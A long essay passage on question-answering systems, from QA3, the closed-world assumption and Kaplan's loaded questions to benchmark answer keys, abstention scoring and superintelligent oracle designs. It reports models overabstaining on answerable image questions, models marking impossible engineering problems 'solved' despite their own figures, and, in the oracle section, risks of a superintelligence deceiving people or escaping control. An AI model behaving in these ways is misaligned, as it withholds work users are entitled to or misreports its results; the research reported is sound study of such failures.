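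QA3 also has two ways of reporting that it has no answer. It prints NO PROOF FOUND when it runs out of time or memory, in which case a longer search might succeed. It prints INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION when it completes the search and the facts imply neither yes nor no, in which case the user needs to supply more facts. No program can always tell these two situations apart, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. Some searches that will never find a proof also never end, so QA3 can only stop them at a limit and print NO PROOF FOUND.

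Green tested QA3 on questions from earlier systems. He entered all the facts from Raphael's program SIR in two hours at a teletype, and QA3 answered essentially every question that SIR had. It also answered all 23 questions in a set that W. S. Cooper published in 1964. Cooper's own program had missed four of these, and another system, DEDUCOM, had missed sixteen. The comparison favors QA3 somewhat, because a person had to translate the facts and questions into logic for it, while SIR and Cooper's program accepted a restricted form of English. Green warned that success on other researchers' test problems might not carry over to practical ones.

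As with machine-checked mathematics, a proof shows only that the answer follows from the axioms. QA2 could use the axioms that every human has two arms and every arm has one hand, along with a rule for multiplying parts, to work out how many hands John had. It printed the answer as TIMES(2, 1). If the real John had lost a hand, the answer would have been wrong even though the proof was still valid.

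### The closed-world assumption

A timetable lists the flights that exist, so if it doesn't show Air Canada flight 103 going from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveler will conclude that the flight doesn't serve that route. QA3 could not draw this conclusion, because a missing entry proves nothing in ordinary logic. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) turned the traveler's reasoning into a formal rule, the closed-world assumption.

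Let *DB* be everything in the database, including any general rules. Let *P*(*c*) be a basic statement, which says that a relation *P* holds among particular named things *c*. "Flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse" is one. The closed-world assumption adds the negation of every basic statement that the database does not imply:

*E* = { ¬*P*(*c*) : *DB* does not imply *P*(*c*) }

The answers to a question are then whatever follows from *DB* and *E* together. Reiter called using *DB* alone, as QA3 does, the open-world assumption.

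An airline that serves 50 cities might have 100 flights, each from one city to another. There are 100 × 50 × 50, or 250,000, statements of the form "flight *f* goes from city *a* to city *b*," and only 100 of them are true. The timetable stores those 100, and under the rule the other 249,900 count as false, so nobody has to write down their negations. BASEBALL had in effect followed the same rule when it printed NO because no game matched.

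The rule works for the timetable because an airline knows all of its own flights. Reiter wrote that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain," and he thought this presumption was justified in most applications. If a clerk forgets to enter a flight, the program will give the same answer it gives about the flight to Toulouse, that no such flight exists.

Reiter also proved that answers of the form "Smith or Jones" can't arise under the closed-world assumption, because every basic statement is either implied by the database or counted as false. This suits the oracle framing well, but the rule produces definite answers even when no one has the knowledge to support them.

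It can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the database contains only the statement that Smith is at work or Jones is at work, or *A* or *B* for short.

1. The database does not imply *A*, so the rule adds "not *A*."
2. The database does not imply *B*, so the rule adds "not *B*."
3. The program now holds that neither man is at work and that at least one of them is.

In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove both "yes" and "no" to any question at all.

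Reiter showed that this can't happen if the database is consistent to begin with and contains only Horn clauses, which include plain facts and rules with a single conclusion, such as "if a flight goes from Boston to Los Angeles, it serves meals." A timetable and a table of baseball scores both fit this form, but "Smith or Jones is at work" does not. Later researchers weakened the rule so that it no longer treats both men as absent, but the program can then only answer "Smith or Jones," as it did before.

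Some questions need two further assumptions, which Reiter set out alongside this one in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981). The first is that only the things named in the database exist. A program needs this assumption to say whether every team played in July. The second is that different names refer to different things. A program that counts departures by flight number relies on this, and it will count a flight twice if two airlines sell seats on it under their own numbers.

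The closed-world assumption is now part of everyday computing. Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper, credits him with observing that queries in SQL, the standard database language, depend on it.

### Loaded questions

Under the closed-world assumption, a program can give a correct answer to almost any question about its data. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), S. Jerrold Kaplan of the University of Pennsylvania showed that a correct answer can still mislead. In his example, a user asks a typical system which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the system answers no. Asked how many people passed, it answers zero. The user learns that the course was not given that spring only after asking whether it was.

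All of these answers are true. Kaplan called this behavior stonewalling and blamed it on designers who assumed that a correct, direct answer was always cooperative.

The first question has a true direct answer, "none," so its problem is not quite a false presupposition in Belnap and Steel's sense. Kaplan therefore defined the broader idea of a presumption, which is a statement that follows from all of a question's direct answers, or from all but one. Here, answers such as "Alice" or "Alice and Bob" imply that the course took place, and only "none" leaves that open.

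Someone who knew the course had not taken place would know that nobody had failed it, and would have no reason to ask. The question is therefore evidence that the person believes the course took place, and answering only "none" reinforces that belief. This reasoning doesn't apply to examiners or trial lawyers, who often ask questions they know the answers to, and Kaplan limited his claim to cooperative conversation. People looking things up in a database are usually cooperating in this sense.

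Kaplan's own system, CO-OP, detected many false presumptions with very little extra machinery. His example is "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?"

1. CO-OP represents the question as a chain of four linked sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics.
2. It searches the database for the whole chain. If it finds any matching students, it lists them and stops.
3. If it finds none, it searches for each shorter connected piece of the chain. There are nine of these: the four sets alone, three pairs and two groups of three.
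4. It reports a smallest piece that has no match.

If there are no linguistics courses, the search for "linguistics courses" fails, and so does the search for "Fs in linguistics courses." CO-OP reports the failure of the smaller search by replying, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." From this reply, the user can also infer the direct answer, that no student got an F in a linguistics course. For the CIS500 question, the same method would trace the empty result to the course and term, if the database recorded when each course took place.

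CO-OP needed no special knowledge of universities for this, because it took the pieces from the wording of the question and the facts from the database. The extra searches also added no work when the original search succeeded. Kaplan ran the system on a live database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which recorded the center's computer users, projects and sponsors. In his sample session, a computer science chairperson wants money to study mass storage and asks who sponsors active projects in it. CO-OP replies, "I don't know of any projects in mass storage."

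That wording is also more careful than "there are none." The database covered projects at one research center, so the closed-world assumption was reasonable for those projects but not for research funding in general, which a chairperson could still seek elsewhere.

### What CO-OP could not catch

CO-OP checked a question's presumptions only when the search found nothing. Later in the same session, the chairperson asked "Who is the contact at Nasa Headquarters?" Each project had its own contact, and CO-OP listed them all without mentioning that the question presumed there was only one. This did no harm, since the list showed which project each person handled.

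A successful search can hide worse problems. Mays (1980), in *Failures in Natural Language Systems*, gives the example of a naval database with current positions for friendly ships but badly outdated ones for enemy ships. Someone who asks where an enemy ship is will get a position, so Kaplan's check never runs. A program can also compute a meaningless average of social security numbers.

Even when the check ran, it could miss the real mistake. Mays's example is "Which faculty take courses?" CO-OP could discover that no faculty member was taking a course, which might sound like a fact about this semester. In the university database Mays describes, however, faculty can only teach courses, so no update to the records would change the answer. Mays built a system that checked a question against a description of how the database was organized and could explain that faculty teach courses and students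 take them. He left his proposals for outdated records and meaningless averages for future work.

Other presumptions depend on knowledge that is in neither the question nor the database. Kaplan pointed out that "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?" presumes that the banquet served hard liquor. CO-OP's method could at best report that there were no Bloody Marys at the banquet. To explain that there was no hard liquor, a system would have to know that a Bloody Mary contains it.

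The limits of a database are especially hard for users to see when they can ask questions in English. Hendrix (1980) noted that people who can ask where two ships are also expect to be able to ask how far apart they are, even though the database doesn't store distances. That answer is easy to compute, but others can't be derived from the data. Sparck Jones (1988), in *Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases*, considers asking "Does Jones manufacture green parts?" of a database that records only who supplies what. Jones may well make green parts, so the closed-world "no" would be unjustified. Telling the user that "manufacture" is not in the dictionary is accurate but not much help. A useful reply would explain that the database covers supplying parts but not making them, and someone would have to give the system that knowledge in advance.

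Sparck Jones also noticed that, with Kaplan's method, the user may have to wait through a large search before learning that the question was faulty. Language models have a different problem, because they often have no complete set of records to check a presumption against. *CREPE* (2022), a test of how models handle false presuppositions, cites Kaplan's corrective replies. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that unreliable checking makes a model's answers worse in general.

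Sparck Jones judged that by the late 1980s builders could make respectable English interfaces to databases, but not ones that handled mistaken questions well. She expected few serious problems when users already knew the database well, but English interfaces were meant for people who didn't.

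## Answer keys and the scoring of language models

The designers of BASEBALL could define a correct answer as whatever a search of the stored games returned. Language models take questions on any subject, and no comparable database defines their correct answers. Researchers who want to measure a model's accuracy therefore write an answer key in advance and count an answer as correct if it matches the key.

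Someone has to choose the questions, write the reference answers and decide what counts as a match. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes all three steps for a set of 50 research problems in theoretical physics. The team asked specialists for problems with a known solution that was easy to check, hard to guess and not yet in print. Each specialist's own solution became the reference answer. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the team reworked the problems to have numerical answers. One contributor had asked how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version specifies the axion's speed, two possible masses and the properties of the material, so the answer is two numbers.

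The need for an answer key therefore shaped the questions before any model was tested on them. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found the right question. The best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems, but that score covers only this late stage of a physicist's work.

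Most tests require comparing words, which is harder than comparing numbers. The strictest method, exact match, gives credit only if the reply and the key are the same text after minor tidying. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) tested this method on DROP, a reading test, by rewording correct answers without changing their meaning. The official exact-match score fell from 100 percent to 33.3 percent. The size of the drop is uncertain (95 percent interval, 36 to 92 points), but even the low end is large.

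Many recent tests use a second language model as the judge. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared a model judge and a text-matching program against carefully reviewed labels for 240 replies. The model judge agreed with the labels 97.1 percent of the time and the program 83.8 percent. The model judge is more accurate, but using it means that whether an answer counts as correct depends on another model's output.

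### What the early keys left out

This form of test goes back to 1999, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened a question-answering track. The organizers picked short factual questions that had an answer somewhere in a collection of news articles, and human assessors judged the snippets that programs returned. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, used a program to mark the answers instead. Crowdworkers wrote over 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia, and every answer was a stretch of text from the passage, so a system could safely assume that each question had an answer and that the passage contained it.

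*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) dropped the assumption that the passage always contains the answer. Its dataset, SQuAD 2.0, added over 50,000 questions that look like the others but can't be answered from the passage, about a third of the enlarged set. A strong system scored 86 percent on the original test and 66 percent on the new one, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions to fool machines, so their share of the dataset doesn't show how often people ask unanswerable questions.

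Questions from real users have other problems. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) looked for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a test built from Google searches. More than half of the questions were ambiguous, for example because they could refer to more than one event. Some of the possible readings may never have occurred to the person searching, but a key with one answer will still mark a system wrong for correctly answering a reading that the key's author did not have in mind. *AmbigQA*'s remedy is to pair each answer with a reworded question that it fits, much as the builders of BASEBALL had suggested for the phrase "most of their games." *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that 14 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, the larger collection behind NQ-Open, had been marked as bad.

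False presuppositions are also common. *CREPE* found them in 25 percent of questions from online forums where people go for information. The models of the time were moderately good at finding what a question presupposed but struggled to tell whether it was true, largely because they could not retrieve the right evidence. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* argues that many later benchmarks contain far more false presuppositions than real use does. The two findings are compatible, because forum users often ask about subjects that are new to them, and even so, three-quarters of their questions contain no false presuppositions.

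### The incentive to guess

Scoring against a key also affects what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes researchers asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, and none abstained or asked where the letters came from.

An earlier version of that paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), traces such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has hardly seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Errors aren't inevitable, though. A program with a calculator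 and a database of questions and answers would make none if it printed "I don't know" in response to everything else, and BASEBALL was close to such a program.

In the second stage, developers could train the model to abstain, but the usual scoring discourages it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and zero for abstaining, so even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that, of ten influential benchmarks, nine scored answers as right or wrong with no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

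Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2). If a model is 60 percent confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90 percent confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

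A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses with a one-in-four chance of success, getting 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
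| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The first row is ordinary scoring, and a developer who goes by it will choose the model that guesses.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, and some AI tests use them too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models from −100 to 100 on 6,000 questions, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. This amounts to a confidence threshold of about 0.5. But Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests of this kind will change much while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing. They want explicit thresholds added to the mainstream benchmarks.

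### Objections to stated thresholds

A model can follow the rule only if it can roughly estimate its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the scoring provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that this estimate is accurate.

Models also apply the threshold badly. Kalai and colleagues tested their rule on four frontier models in 2026. According to Moon, all four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each scored worse than a model that never answers.

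Smaller models respond to being offered the option to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models also kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was far larger than the reward for a correct answer.

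Training helps somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier failed attempts to train one model to follow any threshold a user states. Moon trained a model on two thresholds and found that it answered 17 percent of questions at 0.3 but 31 percent at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added a request to keep replies short, that version went back to answering 93 percent of the questions.

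Another option is to have a program decide whether to give the model's answer. The program asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, corrects that figure using past results, and withholds the answer if the figure is too low. In Moon's tests, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But when the corrections were based on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the program could do worse than never answering.

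None of this refutes the proposal, which concerns what developers should reward. Developers have had little reason to train for thresholds that hardly any leading benchmark uses. A more basic difficulty is that *p* is the probability of matching the key. In the cup-of-rice example from the six conditions, a model might know the calories in both dry and cooked rice but be unable to tell which the key's author meant. Its chance of a match is then about one half, so at a threshold of 0.75 it should say "I don't know," even though the useful reply gives both figures. Kalai and colleagues concede that "correct," "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that their analysis leaves out cases where the right answer depends on something the user meant but did not write.

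Judging whether an answer is right and judging whether a question can be answered also seem to be separate skills. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that in five small open models, uncertainty about an answer was a poor guide to whether the question was answerable, and detecting that took a different internal signal. A confidence threshold helps when the facts are unavailable to the machine, but much less when the question has a false presupposition or a double meaning.

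### Tests of abstention

OpenAI's summary of this research, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some real questions are unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models recognize such questions. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts the reasons for abstaining into six groups. The answer may be unknown to everyone, out of date, or a matter of personal viewpoint. The question may rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail, or have an unclear purpose. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram leaves out the dog's weight. Other examples are math and science problems with everything before the final question deleted.

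One study tested 20 models and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each one abstained. A small language model classified the responses as abstentions or not, and it was right in 88 percent of the cases that people checked. Abstention rates ranged from nearly 100 percent on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

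Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. In two models, abstention fell by an average of 24 percent compared with the versions they were built from, and it fell even on math problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail and gave a definite final answer, even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on problems with clear-cut correct answers, which would make the habit a product of the answer key. Instructions on when to abstain helped, but the team doubted that they addressed the underlying weakness.

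Those models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the best current ones are much better at noticing that something is missing. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. Twelve of the questions lack the evidence needed to answer them, and each model tried each of these three times. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts.

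Some models abstain too often. On questions that required recognizing something in the images, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8 percent of attempts and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9 percent, mostly without opening an image. Astra declined to answer 25 of these questions in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so the images contained enough evidence to answer at least those 12.

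Frequent abstention can look like good judgment on a test of unanswerable questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, controlled for this by asking each question in two versions. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, always with the option to abstain. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Eight recent models abstained between 0 and 63 percent of the time when the correct answer was present. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

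The small rise could be harmless or worrying. A model that has no information about the finding can't tell whether the correct answer is missing, so abstaining both times is reasonable. It is worrying when a model picks the right answer in the first version and a wrong one in the second. The questions also passed only automated checks, so some of the keys may be wrong.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, separated ignorance from bad judgment more clearly. They asked 12 models for engineering calculations, some of which were impossible. One question asks how much bend remains in a steel beam after a load is removed, but the load is 30 percent more than the beam can bear. The question presupposes that the beam survives. The main set had 38 impossible problems, and a second set had 32, some with loads or speeds only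 0.01 percent past the limit. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70, GPT-6 Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected a possible problem.

Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 impossible beams, although they could calculate the collapse load very precisely when asked. In 27 replies, the two Opus models stated or printed figures showing that the load or speed was beyond the limit, and still reported the problem as "solved." In a follow-up with new designs, Opus 5 and Gemini rejected every impossible one they were given when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. They had the relevant knowledge but gave a full set of answers when asked for one.

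Results also depend on what counts as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* counts both declining to answer and denying the question's premise, while *DeclineCraft* (2026) separates them. When models could not look anything up, premise denials made up 32.4 percent of their replies to unanswerable questions, and in 9 of 14 model families they were more common than plain abstentions. The person asking may learn much more from a premise denial than from a plain abstention, as in Kaplan's example of the students and the missing course.

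### Wrong keys

When a model's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several physics problems that it had solved correctly. When they took these cases back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and every corrected solution matched Astra's.

They also found two problems whose wording did not specify a convention, and widened the answer key to accept the conventions the models had chosen. The one problem Astra really failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve. Its official solution involves some play on the terms in the question, so even this failure is partly about wording.

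A few wrong answers in a key matter more as scores approach the maximum. If 3 of 50 reference answers are wrong, a flawless solver scores 94 percent. A model that scores 98 percent must have matched at least two of the wrong answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations and models close to the top score.

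Checking only the answers where a model disagrees with the key leaves some errors in place. If an expert and a model both rely on the same faulty formula from a published paper, their answers match and nobody looks again. Mathematics can avoid this because a proof checker doesn't need the answer in advance. Physics has no equivalent for most problems, so once models calculate as well as the people who write the keys, someone has to check the working to find out which is right.

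Easy questions need checking too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to collect questions that people find simple and AI models sometimes get wrong. After testing candidate questions on people, they had 251 groups of related questions, but they then discarded 115 groups because of ambiguity, inaccurate reference answers, trouble with the automatic marking, or variants that changed the task.

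### Right once and right every time

The final exam has 136 groups of four questions. Each group has an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. One question requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times.

On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a much stricter score, the probability that 16 replies to a group of four questions, four replies to each, would all be correct. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four replies drawn from the six are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The score for the group is the product of these chances for its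 questions. A model that gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth five times out of six has 23 correct replies out of 24, or 96 percent, but its score for the group is 5/15, or one third.

The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, ranging from 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2 percent of single tries but scored 63.0 percent on this measure.

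Much of this drop occurs because requiring 16 correct replies in a row magnifies small error rates. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's replies had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being correct, all 16 would be correct only about 70 percent of the time. The model did much better than 70 percent because its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

For the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any error had errors in only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 replies to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong replies to the other three questions combined. A benchmark with only one version of each question would have shown either that all the models had the skill or that most of them lacked it, depending on which version it included.

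These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. There is also no human score to compare with the 85.8 percent, because people answered only the original questions, once each. They correctly answered 90.8 percent of the original questions that were in the final exam. One candidate question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty.

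## The superintelligent question-answerer and the problem of defining accuracy

An answer key works only if somebody already knows the answer. AI safety researchers have long discussed oracles that could have no answer key, because people would build them to answer questions that nobody else can. These researchers worried that a machine far more intelligent than people, acting on badly chosen goals, might do enormous harm before anyone could correct it, and giving such a machine good goals has proved harder than they expected. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) therefore examines a more modest design, a superintelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions.

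The idea is older than that paper. People had suggested it often enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote a reply, *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). In a comment below it, Yudkowsky added that he reconsidered the idea every year or so to ask how much safety it would provide, and that Bostrom thought it might be important. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Many of the dangers involve a machine that deceives people or escapes their control. But even a perfectly cooperative oracle needs a definition of an accurate answer, which is hard to write.

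### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible superintelligences into four "castes." Suppose a town has a parasite in its water. An oracle, asked how to get rid of it, describes a treatment. A genie, told to get rid of it, treats the water and waits for the next command. A sovereign pursues broad goals on its own, so one that looks after public health might treat the water before anyone mentions the parasite. A tool is software that isn't designed to pursue goals, such as a program that calculates how much chlorine kills the parasite.

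The castes differ less in what they can achieve than in how people control them. According to Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), each could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle that can describe any machine can describe a genie.

Bostrom thinks an oracle has less need than a genie or a sovereign to understand what people want. A genie has to account for the town's intention to keep drinking the water, while an oracle can leave that to whoever reads the answer. The reader then has to notice if something is wrong. A chemical that kills the parasite but slowly damages people's kidneys correctly answers the question as the town asked it. Bostrom argues more generally that if a plan meets the wording of a request but defeats its purpose, the result is as bad when people carry it out as when the machine does.

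He also gives an example of a search that met its target in a way nobody intended. Researchers used a program to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular, oscillating signal. The winning circuit looked as if it shouldn't work, but it was a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. An oracle searches for answers that score well on whatever measure its builders call accuracy. If that measure is slightly wrong, a powerful search is more likely than a weak one to find answers that exploit the error.

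### Advisors, question-answerers and predictors

Oracles also differ in the questions they have to settle. Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy, described on LessWrong and based on a draft by Daniel Dewey, divides oracles without goals of their own into three types.

An advisor takes in data about the world and works out what people ought to do. That question has a determinate answer only if somebody supplies a full statement of human values, or a reliable method for finding one, along with a theory of how to choose actions based on those values. Leong, in the more recent *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, favors training models to imitate people whom an AI lab considers wise. This avoids the requirement by changing the question to "What would this person advise?", which is much more likely to have an answer because it is about a particular human being. But the lab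 has to decide who is wise before the training starts.

A question-answerer takes in data and any question a user asks. Muehlhauser argues that building one is no easier than building an advisor, because a user can ask it what we ought to do. If the machine can answer, its builders have already solved the problem of building an advisor, and if it can't, its recommendations on other subjects may neglect things that people value. Readers objected that people already take advice from sources with no grasp of their values, and that drug regulators test a new medicine regardless of who or what designed it. This objection is good when people can first test an answer on a small scale, but weaker for a plan they can carry out only once.

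A predictor takes in past data and gives probabilities for future data. Its questions are the most clearly defined of the three. For example, a thermometer at a weather station will show a specific temperature at noon tomorrow, and nobody has to interpret it. (The forecast may affect what happens, a problem that proposals such as counterfactual oracles try to solve.) The difficulty is turning a person's question into one about data. "Will the economy recover?" has to become a question about a specific statistic on a specific date.

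A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* thought people would probably build forecasting machines before question-answering ones, and that putting an ordinary question to a forecaster would be far from easy. The commenter was roughly right, since language models begin their training by predicting text. Given a question, such a model predicts whatever usually follows similar questions, which may be a popular mistake.

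### Informative accuracy

Armstrong and colleagues ask an oracle for informative accuracy, meaning answers that are accurate in a way that is useful to the person asking, rather than strict truth. Nobody has a precise definition of this. An oracle that puts too much weight on truthfulness will answer "undetermined" to nearly everything, while too much weight on simplicity will make it answer yes or no even when neither fits.

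The question "Is the tap water here safe to drink?" shows why accuracy is hard to define. "Safe" has no exact boundary, and no water is entirely free of risk. A strictly truthful oracle could therefore justify answering "undetermined," but a visitor to a city with good water should get the answer "yes."

A toy model makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that *q* is the share of reasonable ways of making a question precise on which "yes" is correct, and that the oracle follows this rule, for some cutoff *k* greater than ½ and no greater than 1:

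- if *q* ≥ *k*, answer "yes"
- if *q* ≤ 1 − *k*, answer "no"
- otherwise, answer "undetermined"

At *k* = 1, the oracle says "yes" or "no" only when every reading gives the same answer. If "safe" means free of all risk on 5 percent of the readings, then *q* = 0.95 and the oracle tells the visitor "undetermined." At *k* = 0.51, the oracle answers the visitor sensibly. But if 55 percent of reasonable definitions of a suit cover the outfit Zelensky wore in The Hague, the oracle also gives an unqualified "yes" to the question that divided Polymarket's traders.

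No value of *k* suits every question. A visitor can tolerate more imprecision than an engineer who asks whether a bridge is safe. Which readings count also depends on who is asking. If a hospital technician uses the same words to ask about water for a dialysis machine, the answer is no, because tap water needs further treatment before it can be used for dialysis. Besides the facts about the water, the builders need an account of what people are likely to mean and how much imprecision they will accept. An error in that account will produce wrong answers however much the oracle knows about chemistry.

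An informative answer must also be worth having, unlike Braun's correct but useless "someone over three inches tall." *Superintelligence* suggests that an oracle limited to yes-or-no questions may need no measure of how informative its answers are. Having only two possible replies stops the machine from choosing a useless truth, but it makes the other problem worse, because some questions fit neither reply. Bostrom also mentions a version with a third option, "undecided." Its builders must decide how readily the machine should use that option, which is the problem of choosing *k* again.

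A second oracle would not settle the matter either, though Bostrom suggests that comparing several could provide a weak check on their answers. If two independently built machines give different masses for a planet, at least one is wrong, but if they give different answers about the suit, both may be using good definitions. If they agree about the suit, that may only be because their builders chose the same definition.

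Some questions have several true answers that differ in emphasis, and an oracle's choice among them may have large effects. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16*, a later discussion in the same reading group, considered this one of the two basic problems with tool AI. When a question has no simple answer, the commenter argued, an oracle can't "just tell the truth" and is "moonlighting as a sovereign." Suppose a government asks why its last famine happened. Drought, export policy and bad roads may all be true answers, and the government may spend its money on whichever one the oracle puts first.

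### Reporting a probability

Armstrong and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the oracle reports a probability instead of a yes or no. This helps when the facts are uncertain, because an oracle that can give a 70 percent chance of rain doesn't have to either overstate what it knows or say nothing.

It helps much less with the suit, where the facts were public. A 60 percent probability of "yes" could mean the share of people who would call the outfit a suit, the chance that the asker's definition covers it, or the chance that a panel of judges would rule that it is one. These could all be different numbers, so the oracle has to settle which one it is estimating before it can calculate an answer.

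The same gap can open where the question looks perfectly clear. Let *H* be the set of possible outcomes in which the person asking would accept "yes" as correct, and *M* the set in which the machine counts "yes" as correct. The person wants P(*H*), the machine reports P(*M*), and the error is

P(*M*) − P(*H*)

Suppose a patient asks whether a treatment will cure a cancer. The machine counts a patient as cured if no tumor is detectable after a month, which has a 95 percent chance of happening. By "cure" the patient means being alive and free of cancer in five years, which has a 60 percent chance. The machine reports 95 percent. Over many patients, its forecasts prove accurate by its own definition. As an answer to what the patient meant, 95 percent is still 35 percentage points too high, and more medical data won't reduce that error. A probability can express doubt about whether "yes" is correct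 only if the machine's "yes" already means what ours does.

If people graded the machine's past forecasts by their own understanding of "cure," they would discover where the machine's meaning differs from theirs for treatments that doctors already use. The method fails when the two meanings have agreed in every case so far but differ in a new one, as they might for a treatment that removes the tumor by some unfamiliar means and leaves the patient permanently unconscious. This matters because people want a superintelligence mainly for new cases.

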